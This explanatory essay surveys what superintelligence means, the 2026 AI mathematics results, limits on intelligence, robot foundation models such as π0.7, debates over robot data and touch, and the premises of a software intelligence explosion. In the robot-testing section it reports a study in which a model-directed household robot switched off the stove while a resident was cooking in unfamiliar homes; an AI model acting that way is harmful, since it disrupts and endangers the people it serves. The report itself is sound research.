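| One human-level mind running 100 times faster | Passes as a speed superintelligence, if 100 times counts as "much faster" | Fails |
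| The world's best mathematician, unable to run a shop | Fails | Fails |
| Expert level in every field, above it in none | Unclear | Falls between AGI and ASI |

In one year, the million office workers do a million years of work, five times as much as 20,000 experts do in ten years. The copies would easily outdo the experts at processing insurance claims or indexing a national archive. But more copies add little if a problem needs an idea that none of them can have.

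The history of science gives some evidence on how much adding researchers speeds up progress. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reports from his own count that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames limited attention, because scientists can read only so many papers, however many are written. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If the commenter is right, AI copies that could absorb each other's results would avoid much of the problem, but they would face the same difficulty as people if the easy discoveries are gone.

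The fast mind does 100 years of work in a year, compared with the experts' 200,000. Even if the experts lost 99 per cent of their time to meetings and duplicated effort, they would still do twenty times as much useful work as the fast mind. A system can therefore be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but fall far short of Google DeepMind's.

Genewein and colleagues say that a system with expert ability in every field would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though it would not meet their own standard. It might also be superhuman at problems that cross fields. A system with expertise in cardiology, genetics and pharmacology could notice a connection that three specialists consulting each other would miss.

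### The mathematics results of 2026

In 2026 AI came closest to the mathematician who can't run a shop. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers are known but mostly unpublished. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31 per cent, up from a previous best of 19. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems, but its model did better on the 20 that Epoch AI held back. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

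Solving problems that nobody has solved before is stronger evidence. An internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* calls it the first AI proof that a top mathematics journal would probably have published if people had produced it without AI. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The model took about 88 hours to find it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

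OpenAI then released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

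Mathematicians have verified only part of this work. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant and one formally verified.

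A Lean proof doesn't settle everything either. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The same article describes a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. OpenAI is withholding that proof while five physicists examine it, so outsiders can't yet judge it.

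Some of the results look qualitatively different from human mathematics. The batch includes a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". Aaronson thought almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs.

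In other cases people were not far behind. Three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours of an AI proof of Unique Games spread, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026). Aaronson says colleagues had been getting close to solving another of the problems AI solved, which concerns the limits of simple quantum circuits. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from an earlier batch used recent human ideas without proper credit. An AI that finishes such a proof first may be only a few years ahead of the field.

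These results cannot show that the model passes Google DeepMind's test. The 88 hours spent on Navier–Stokes are about a thousandth of ten years, which is more than fast enough. But the mathematicians the model beat never worked as a coordinated team of tens of thousands. The published results are also selected successes. Sutherland wants OpenAI to release the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve.

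The evidence on breadth is mixed. The manuscripts cover number theory, algebra, geometry, logic and mathematical physics. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a guide to part of the collection, lists 40 families in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. OpenAI says in *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* that the unit-distance proof came from a general-purpose model not specially trained for mathematics. This suggests that developers didn't have to build a separate system for each field, whereas they did for chess and protein structure.

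However, all these fields share two features that most work lacks. Their problems have exact statements, and a proof is either valid or not. The model did worse at the parts of a mathematician's job that are harder to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI garbage, according to Infobae. Ryan Williams and Or Zamir also noticed something the company may have missed. In an intermediate step of a long OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication, they spotted a possible solution to a different problem that had been open since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the solution still needs confirmation.

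None of the released models that Epoch AI tested that autumn met its standard for ordinary staff work. The unreleased mathematics model may be better at such work, but there is no public test of it. Its mathematics results are strong evidence that AI can be superhuman across much of one very large field, but weak evidence that AI is close to superhuman in "virtually all" fields.

### The advantages of being software

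An AI no smarter than a person would still have advantages because it is software. Genewein and colleagues list faster input and output, faster thinking, larger memory, and the ability to move to better computers, copy itself perfectly and share experience. Language models can already read several books in seconds.

The possible gain in thinking speed is large but uncertain. *Superintelligence 5* cites Bostrom's comparison, in which computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons. But a component does less than a neuron, and nobody knows how many steps a computer needs to imitate one. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, offers a guess of at most about a thousand sequential steps. If that is right, an AI on purpose-built hardware could still think about 10,000 times faster than a brain.

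Copying would change how organisations train and hire. A company could train one AI to do its purchasing, then start a thousand copies that already remember every supplier, and stop them when demand falls. Copies can also pool what they learn. If one discovered that a supplier always delivers late, the developers could use its records to train all the others. This has limits, because watching someone else's decisions isn't always enough to learn how to make them. Biological brains may also have advantages, such as using less energy.

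These advantages make it hard to separate human-level from superhuman AI, because "human-level" describes one copy running at one speed. A firm with an AI as good as a competent tax adviser could run as many copies as it could afford. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, the same budget would pay for about a thousand times as many copies after five years. They treat large groups of cooperating AIs as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, but a group of competent copies would become superintelligent only if its size and organisation could make up for the limits of each member.

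### What intelligence alone cannot do

A superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics. It couldn't send a signal faster than light or compute without using energy, and anything it designed would take time and materials to build.

It would also lack information that nobody has collected. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially:

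E(t) = E₀ × 2^(t / d)

Here E₀ is the initial error, t is the elapsed time and d is the time the error takes to double. If d is two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. Better reasoning can make full use of the available measurements but can't replace missing ones.

Many experiments are slow because the thing they study is slow. To find out whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years, researchers have to wait ten years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome. Suppose that a fraction w of a project consists of waiting and that AI makes the rest of it s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by this factor:

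1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

If waiting takes up 40 per cent of the project, even infinitely fast thinking would finish it only 2.5 times faster. Google DeepMind's test demands tenfold speed, but no system could complete a ten-year trial in one year. That demand makes sense only for work that consists mainly of thinking.

A cleverer researcher might also need fewer experiments, which would reduce w. In his essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which predates his book of the same title, Bostrom says that human brain power is arguably the main limit on the pace of civilisation, because every invention had to come from a human mind. Even if that was true in the past, something else, such as laboratory time, would probably become the main limit once intelligence was plentiful.

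Mathematics limits what a superintelligence could do, too. No program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop. Other problems have solutions, but finding them may take too many steps. In 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden, and proving that no shorter one existed took another fourteen months. The full computation used about 85 years of processor time, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026).

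Some supposed limits may turn out to be wrong. The exponential time hypothesis says, roughly, that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes time that must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Hundreds of papers had used this assumption. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that it is false, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation appeared within a month. In December, Eurasia Review still described the results as claims and added that they leave open the larger P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

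Genewein and colleagues warn that the known limits aren't enough to determine whether a superintelligence could do specific things such as curing ageing. Research on ageing involves slow experiments and incomplete measurements, but nobody knows how many experiments or measurements a cure would require.

### Whether superintelligence is a useful category

Some critics doubt that "superintelligence" describes a definite point on any scale. Intelligence consists of many abilities, and there is no agreed way to give a single score to a system that is excellent at proofs but bad at running a shop. People also become more capable as their tools improve, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress in *AI as Normal Technology*, so the threshold for "above human" keeps rising.

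Genewein and colleagues reply that a scale exists at least in theory. They base their definitions on a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the paper's co-authors, which averages a system's performance over every task that a computer could describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is a task, and V is the system's expected reward on that task. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. On this scale intelligence is continuous, and superintelligence is a region well above human level, with no sharp border.

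The measure has serious weaknesses as an answer to the critics. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding K. The measure also weights tasks by how simple they are, which has little to do with whether people care about them.

A simpler reply doesn't need the formula. If a system beats every human organisation at virtually everything, it ranks higher under almost any sensible way of combining abilities. How to weigh mathematics against shopkeeping matters only while the system is ahead in some fields and behind in others. The critics are therefore right that we may not be able to identify the day AI becomes superintelligent, but that doesn't make the category incoherent.

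The word "superintelligence" is less informative when it is used loosely. In November 2026 the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture about the power of quantum computers, produced by its research system with an unreleased Anthropic model. One of the company's researchers had developed the system, given it the problem and checked the results, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). In September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which a company could adopt regardless of what its AI can do.

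## Machines that can do physical work anywhere

Physical general capability, the robot milestone, covers plumbing, nursing, farming and housework in unfamiliar places, along with most of the other jobs that Dingel and Neiman classified as impossible to do from home. The mathematics results of 2026 are almost no evidence of how near this milestone is, because proving theorems involves no physical work.

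This milestone has four requirements. Machines need skill on unfamiliar tasks, so that a plumbing robot can cope with pipes nobody has shown it. They need reliability and speed, because a restaurant can't use a robot that breaks one plate in ten or takes an hour to lay a table. They need adequate hardware, such as hands that can hold a wet glass, some sense of contact, and batteries that last a shift. There must also be enough of them, at a price customers will pay. The first three requirements make general physical work feasible, while numbers and price determine how widely it spreads.

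### Four cases that fall short

| Case | Skill on unfamiliar tasks | Reliability and speed | Hardware | Numbers and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robot | Comes from the human operator | Depends on the operator and the connection | Good enough for whatever the operator can manage | Needs an operator as well as a robot |
| Driverless taxi | One task, on varied streets | High, with remote help in odd situations | Good enough for driving | In service in several US cities |
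| Robot that excels in one factory | Little or none elsewhere | Very high | Good enough for its own task | Affordable for that task |
| Person following an AI's instructions through an earpiece | Knowledge from the AI, handling from the person | Human | A human body | Needs a person for every job |

A teleoperated robot moves human labour to another place instead of replacing it, but it lets researchers test the robot's body separately from its control software. If a skilled operator can do a job through the robot's arms, the hardware is good enough and the missing part is the AI. If the operator fails too, better AI alone may not help.

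A driverless taxi can handle busy public streets, but it can only drive. A factory robot is more reliable than any person, but only in the factory where it was set up. A person with no training as an electrician could rewire a house by following an AI's instructions through an earpiece, but this would be an achievement of knowledge-work AI rather than robotics, because a human would still be doing the physical work.

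### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for up to a billion years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec argued that people find it hard because their brains have had little time to master it, and that it may not be very difficult in itself.

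Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill's age can't fully explain why it is hard to automate. Basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that the skill must have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction, so that natural selection kept improving it.

Erdil estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information. Recording the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. He argues that genes therefore can't contain a finished ability to climb or catch. Evolution could only improve the brain's design and its method of learning, and each person then learns how to move through experience.

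Erdil then compares the brain with AI. A brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so everything that person has learned took 10^23 to 10^25 operations. Leading AI systems already use more computation than this, and much more data. Where people are still better, the brain must have better algorithms, which Erdil expects mainly in vital, evolutionarily old skills such as sight and movement.

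Natural selection leaves little variation in the skills it has worked on longest, so nearly everyone can pick up a cup, but one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. Erdil uses this variation to make rough forecasts. He expects AI to automate a task earlier if the best people far outperform the median person with the same training. In December 2024 he predicted that AI would automate mathematical research and software engineering early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons late. Progress over the next two years fitted that order, but a forecaster who looked only for plentiful training data and easily checked answers would have made a similar prediction.

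Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox as a general rule. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox is bound to look true among them.

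Narayanan's main counterexample is computer vision. Recognising objects used to be a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines. Around 2012, neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became much better at it, even though eyesight is an ability that evolved long ago. He warns that a similar breakthrough could surprise people who feel safe because robotics is hard. The paradox gives a reason to expect plumbing to be difficult for machines, but it doesn't help estimate how long that will last.

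### How a robot foundation model works

Most industrial robots repeat movements that engineers have programmed. A robot foundation model is a large neural network that learns from many robots and tasks, and its developers hope it will also perform tasks it wasn't trained on. The San Francisco company Physical Intelligence introduced one such model, π0.7, in April 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it.

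The core of π0.7 is Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion parameters. Before robot training begins, it has learned from text and images but has never controlled a robot. It can already connect the word "spoon" with a picture of one, and both with soup.

The next step uses demonstrations. Human operators steer robots through tasks such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the operator's commands. The model learns to predict the next commands from the recent images and joint positions. Training adjusts the model, π, to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

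log π(a | o, C)

Here, a is the next short sequence of movements, o is what the robot has recently observed, and C is the context, including the instruction. The quantity is high when the model gives a high probability to the movements the operator made.

Physical Intelligence also trains on failed attempts, clumsy demonstrations and first-person videos of people doing chores. Copying failures would normally make a robot worse, so the robot recordings carry labels for speed, quality (from 1 to 5) and mistakes. When the robot performs a task, the developers ask the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. With these labels, π0.7 kept improving as the developers added more data of lower average quality, whereas the extra data could reduce its performance if the labels were left out.

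Reinforcement learning can enable a robot to outperform its human teachers. The robot attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that leads to success. Physical Intelligence used this method to produce specialist models for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It then trained a general model, π0.7, on recordings of the specialists at work. In the company's tests, π0.7 roughly matched each specialist.

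A separate part of the network, with 860 million adjustable numbers, produces the movements. It starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a smooth sequence of 50 commands, enough for one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands while the model prepares a new sequence from fresh images.

Two further models help with longer jobs. One splits "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". The other generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which specifies details that the words leave out, such as how to grasp the handle. Running one robot this way takes a lot of computing power. π0.7 runs on an H100, an expensive data-centre chip, and the image model uses four of them.

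### Results in unfamiliar homes and on unfamiliar tasks

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that did not appear in its training data. Ai and colleagues gave the robot 14 series of three to six instructions, which included tidying objects and cleaning up spills. They report a high success rate, well above that of the company's earlier models. This rate is measured per instruction, so it is higher than the share of series the robot completed in full.

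Another test used a robot with two heavy industrial arms, on which the company had never recorded any laundry folding. π0.7 folded shirts successfully in 80 per cent of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, succeeded in 80.6 per cent when they steered the robot themselves. The AI therefore matched skilled people working through an unfamiliar machine, but an adult using their own hands would hardly ever fail. The operators' result also suggests that better AI would not remove all the difficulty, because some of it lies in the arms and in how people control them.

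In the test that attracted the most attention, π0.7 was asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It made a few false starts and did only part of the task. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives success rates of 5 per cent without guidance and 95 per cent when a person talked the robot through each step. The company then used the recorded instructions to train a model that could give them in the person's place.

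The task's novelty is open to dispute. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports that a long search of the training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from a public collection. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the public recordings show a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a potato. The developers say it is hard to measure how new a test is when the training data are so broad.

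Other developers have measured a steep drop in success rates outside familiar settings. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which a real robot had to put a bag, a fan and a piece of foam into the right bins. The success rate was 58 per cent in the setting where the developers had collected the training data, but 24 per cent when they changed the robot, the workspace or the positions of the objects. On a different robot, success at folding towels fell from 67 to 43 per cent.

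All these results come from the systems' developers. Outsiders rarely have the same robots, so it is easier for them to check results in simulation. The RoboCasa365 benchmark, for example, consists of simulated kitchen tasks. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports that the benchmark's maintainer re-tested one system with 30 attempts at each of 50 tasks, and that it succeeded in 354 of the 1,500 attempts. The system moved an object from the sink to the counter in 29 of 30 attempts, but turned off the stove in only four and never fetched the toast.

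*EmbodiedRSI* (2026) reports that another system scored much higher on the same benchmark, at 77.0 per cent. On combinations of skills that were absent from the robot model's training, it scored 71.3 per cent, against 40.1 for the best alternative. These are the developers' own figures, but if they hold up in a re-test, they would be a large advance, at least in simulation. Earlier models often failed on this benchmark in mundane ways. *RoboCasa365* (2026) describes models that left a bowl on the edge of the microwave or tried to light the wrong burner.

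| Test | Who measured it | Setting | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 folding shirts with unfamiliar arms | Developer | Real robot | 80%; human operators 80.6% |
| π0.7 loading an air fryer | Developer | Real robot | 5% without guidance, 95% with it |
| RhinoVLA sorting three objects | Developer | Real robot | 58% in a familiar setting, 24% in a new one |
| LY-GWM on RoboCasa365 | Benchmark's maintainer | Simulation | 23.6% of 1,500 attempts |
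| EmbodiedRSI on RoboCasa365 | Developer | Simulation | 77.0% |

Testing a robot in only one home can also miss dangerous behaviour. *HomeLoop* (2026) used a Gemma model to direct a household robot in simulated homes. The model passed 11 tasks in the main house but failed nine of them in at least one of ten other homes. In seven of the eight homes used for one task, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking, although it had done nothing forbidden in the main house. A simple scripted program completed all the same tasks, so they were feasible.

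### From a success rate to a finished job

Physical jobs consist of many steps, and one bad step can spoil the whole job. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing without an error is:

P = p^n

A robot that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time completes a 20-step job only about 36 per cent of the time. With 99 per cent success per step, it completes the job about 82 per cent of the time. To finish 99 jobs out of 100, it can fail at only about one step in 2,000.

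The formula is too pessimistic for a robot that notices its mistakes. If it can retry each failed step once, a success rate of 95 per cent per attempt becomes 99.75 per cent per step, and the chance of finishing the job rises from 36 to 95 per cent. If one failure in five does lasting damage that rules out a second attempt, such as breaking a glass, the chance of finishing falls to about 79 per cent. Learning to recover may therefore bring larger gains than learning to move more precisely, but only where mistakes do no lasting damage.

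Proving that a robot is reliable also takes many trials. A robot that fails one time in ten has about a 4 per cent chance of completing 30 trials without a failure. To be reasonably confident that it fails less than once in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 successes in a row. Published robot tests are usually far smaller, so they can show that a robot is promising but not that it is reliable enough to work unsupervised in a family's kitchen.

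A robot's speed is easy to overlook in a demonstration. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) includes a video of a customer's robot in Utah played at twice real speed. The company labels it clearly, but a viewer who misses the label would think the robot works twice as fast as it does. Slowness hardly matters for some jobs, since a machine that folds laundry can work all night, but it makes a robot much less useful as a waiter or nurse.

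### What driverless cars suggest

Driverless cars are the nearest precedent for general-purpose robots because they already work among strangers. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls that Waymo's software already handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago. The date when it would reach 99.99 per cent proved very hard to predict, although people had thought they could work it out.

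Household robots may not need as long as self-driving cars. A badly folded shirt does no harm, so a company can sell a laundry robot with an error rate that would be intolerable in a car. Housework is harder in other ways, because a robot has to handle objects all day with many-jointed arms, while a driver mostly avoids contact and needs only a steering wheel and two pedals. The history of self-driving cars is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extrapolate from 99 per cent reliability, but it isn't a basis for predicting how many years household robots will need.

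A robot can also work well and still spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, Lee visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship were delivering lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, though he suspects the cost of repairs, the human labour the robots still require, and thin profit margins.

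### Robots at work in 2026

In a conversation, Cotra gave a rough figure of "thousands or tens of thousands of units" for the output of humanoid robots, and she agreed that the robots are not very useful yet. Most humanoids are still learning from teleoperators or in simulators, according to Scientific American. Lee says that a simpler machine can usually do 90 per cent of a task more cheaply, as long as a person does the rest.

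Robots that do paid work mostly have simpler bodies and narrower jobs. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) describes package-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded. They have sorted more than 100 million packages in four years. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. Waymo's taxis also depend on human operators, who log in remotely when a car meets something unfamiliar.

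Robot foundation models have begun to reach such workplaces. Nakamura (2026) reports in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* that Weave Robotics uses Physical Intelligence's models to fold clothes for a laundry in San Francisco, while the company Ultra uses them to pack orders in warehouses. The same underlying AI can serve both jobs, but a customer normally trains the model further on recordings of its own task, watches where the robot fails, and records more examples of those movements. A robot with physical general capability would not need a new round of training for every job.

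The business is also at an early stage. Physical Intelligence opened a test version of its service to outside companies in October 2026, with a waiting list. Two weeks later it was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion, although it had no revenue, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). The valuation reflects what investors expect from such robots and is not evidence of what the robots can do.

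### The dispute over data

Chatbots learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had been keeping records of how to move a robot's motors. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of in 2025 amounted to about one year of data and had taken almost a year to collect. He calculates that, at that rate, collecting a comparable amount of robot data would take 100,000 years.

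Goldberg doesn't expect the rate of collection to stay the same. If the amount collected doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years of recordings in about 17 years. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would record that much in ten years. But recordings are useful only if they are varied, because a million hours of a robot welding the same car door would teach it almost nothing about working in a kitchen.

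Simulation can produce unlimited data and works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, but Goldberg considers it unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction between surfaces that look smooth, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. The high scores on simulated kitchen tasks should therefore count for less than the same scores on real robots.

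Videos of people are also plentiful. YouTube's roughly 35,000 years of video would fill only about a third of Goldberg's gap even if every minute were useful. A video doesn't record forces or motor commands, and computers can't yet recover exact finger movements from a flat picture. Developers reply that a model may not need exact movements. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that robot foundation models become able to learn tasks from videos of people as the models grow.

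The labels in π0.7's training data also let developers scale up with recordings of robots practising on their own, including their failures, which cost less than hours of expert teleoperation. The air fryer example suggests that a model can learn a task from few closely matching examples, though the bottle in the drawer weakens that evidence. The estimate also assumes that robots need as much data as chatbots do. People need less, since they learn to use their hands within a few years. If Erdil is right that the brain's advantage comes from its algorithms, better algorithms could close much of the gap without new recordings.

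Goldberg expects large neural networks to produce general-purpose robots eventually. In the meantime, he recommends combining the networks with traditional engineering to build machines that do one job reliably and collect data as they work. Ambi gathered 22 years of robot data in four years this way. Other roboticists would rather seek much more data from the start, and The Robot Report describes the debate as heated.

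### Whether robots need a sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built both humanoid and warehouse robots, argues that more data may not help if it is the wrong kind. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he claims that today's humanoids will not become dexterous despite the billions of dollars investors are spending on their training.

Brooks argues that when machine learning succeeded at recognising speech, labelling images and producing language, engineers had first converted the raw signal into a form that suited the task. They could do this because people had spent a long time learning to record and transmit sound, pictures and text. No comparable technology exists for touch, yet companies such as Figure and Tesla are training humanoid robots mainly on videos of people's hands.

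Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Most robot hands are still two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

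The woman did eventually light the match, which suggests that losing the finest touch can make a task slow rather than impossible. The experiment doesn't prove that vision alone is enough, because she could still feel forces through the rest of her hand and her muscles. Robots may also be able to use substitutes for fine touch. Clara Collier, interviewing Cotra and Lee, mentions the argument that driverless cars make up for imperfect cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Pressure and infrared sensors might similarly make up for imperfect touch in robot hands.

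Results since September 2025 have weakened part of Brooks's case. He had cited a list of 15 everyday tasks from his colleague Benjie Holson as examples of what humanoids could not do. Three months later, Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved several very difficult tasks in its own "Robot Olympics" by training its model further. Although the company's π0.7 model receives only camera images and joint positions and controls simple two-finger grippers, it can make a peanut butter sandwich and peel vegetables, at least to some extent.

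These successes don't show whether touch matters for harder work. Brooks, following Holson, had already agreed that a robot can fold towels and T-shirts by sight, because errors of one to three centimetres do no harm. Results for precise work are more mixed. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) used depth images from a simulator to test control programs on arrangements of objects that the developers had kept hidden. After a round of improvement, the programs poured liquid into a cup every time and fastened screws in 82 per cent of attempts, but plugged in a charger in only 23 per cent and inserted a key in 18 per cent. The screw results show that some precise tasks are possible, while the key and charger results fit Brooks's view that contact is the difficult part.

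Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by their software than by their hardware, as she thinks driverless cars were. Lee puts more weight on the difficulty of matching the human hand and on durability, since a robot that returns to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor can't replace a worker. Teleoperation could help settle this. If expert operators could do most household and repair work through existing robots, Cotra would probably be right. In the shirt-folding experiment, a small test of this kind, the experts failed about one time in five, though they might have done much better with more practice on those arms.

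The two sides' forecasts remain far apart. Scientific American reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips for robots, called this "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025. Six months later, Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He also advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot because it may fall. Brooks could be right about humanoids even if wheeled robots with grippers are doing a great deal of housework by then.

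### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Some researchers have argued that a machine can't be truly intelligent without a body. If they're right, knowledge-work AI would have to wait for progress in robotics. Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that the sure way to build a thinking machine was to replace every part of a person with machinery and let the result "roam the countryside", but he rejected this as too hard for the technology of his time. Rodney Brooks has spent his career on embodied intelligence, the idea that intelligence develops through sensing and acting in the world.

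Language models seriously challenge this idea. Brooks acknowledges that researchers expected a machine to need some experience of the world before it could use language well, and that language models succeeded without it. Whatever these systems still lack, they have proved new theorems and completed freelance projects without a body.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, holds a related but weaker view. He argues that human-level intelligence requires a model of how the physical world behaves, and that a machine can't learn one from text alone. But it could learn one from video, so his argument doesn't require the machine to have a body. The freelance tests offer some support, since a system with a poor grasp of space might be expected to produce the house that changed shape and the crude bathroom model. But the same systems also had trouble with files and software, so a poor grasp of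 space is only one possible explanation.

Narayanan doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill. It may depend on common sense and other abilities that animals acquired long before people began to reason. That could explain why AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in law or management. He also cites the quick and certain feedback that mathematics provides, which could equally explain the difference and has nothing to do with bodies.

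Robot foundation models complicate the idea further, because knowledge has so far transferred largely from language to robots. π0.7 began as a model of text and images, and it uses what it learned there to recognise an object that a person would use to eat soup. But although it knew about air fryers, it needed coaching to operate one reliably. Language models may also depend more on physical experience than they appear to, since the people who wrote their training text had handled the things they described. An AI can learn from that experience second-hand, so it doesn't need a body to do most desk work, though it may still need one to learn how hard to grip a glass.

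## From knowledge-work AI to superintelligence

An AI that can do any job at a computer can also do the job of improving AI. If each improvement helps it find the next one sooner, progress could keep speeding up without new chips or more human researchers. This acceleration is called a software intelligence explosion. People who expect superintelligence to follow knowledge-work AI within a few years, or even months, usually expect it to come about this way.

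The argument has five premises:

1. AI research is desk work, so a sufficiently good AI can do it.
2. Developers can run many copies of that AI, which multiplies the research effort.
3. More research effort speeds up progress even when the supply of chips is fixed.
4. Each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to more than pay for the next improvement.
5. The gains reach virtually all intellectual fields, including those in which nobody can easily check the answers.

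An intelligence explosion can end in superintelligence only if all five claims are true. If one of them is false, superintelligence could still arrive, but more slowly, as companies buy more chips and human researchers find better methods.

### AI research as a job for AI

AI research is desk work. Researchers read papers, think of possible improvements, write code, run experiments remotely in data centres and interpret the results.

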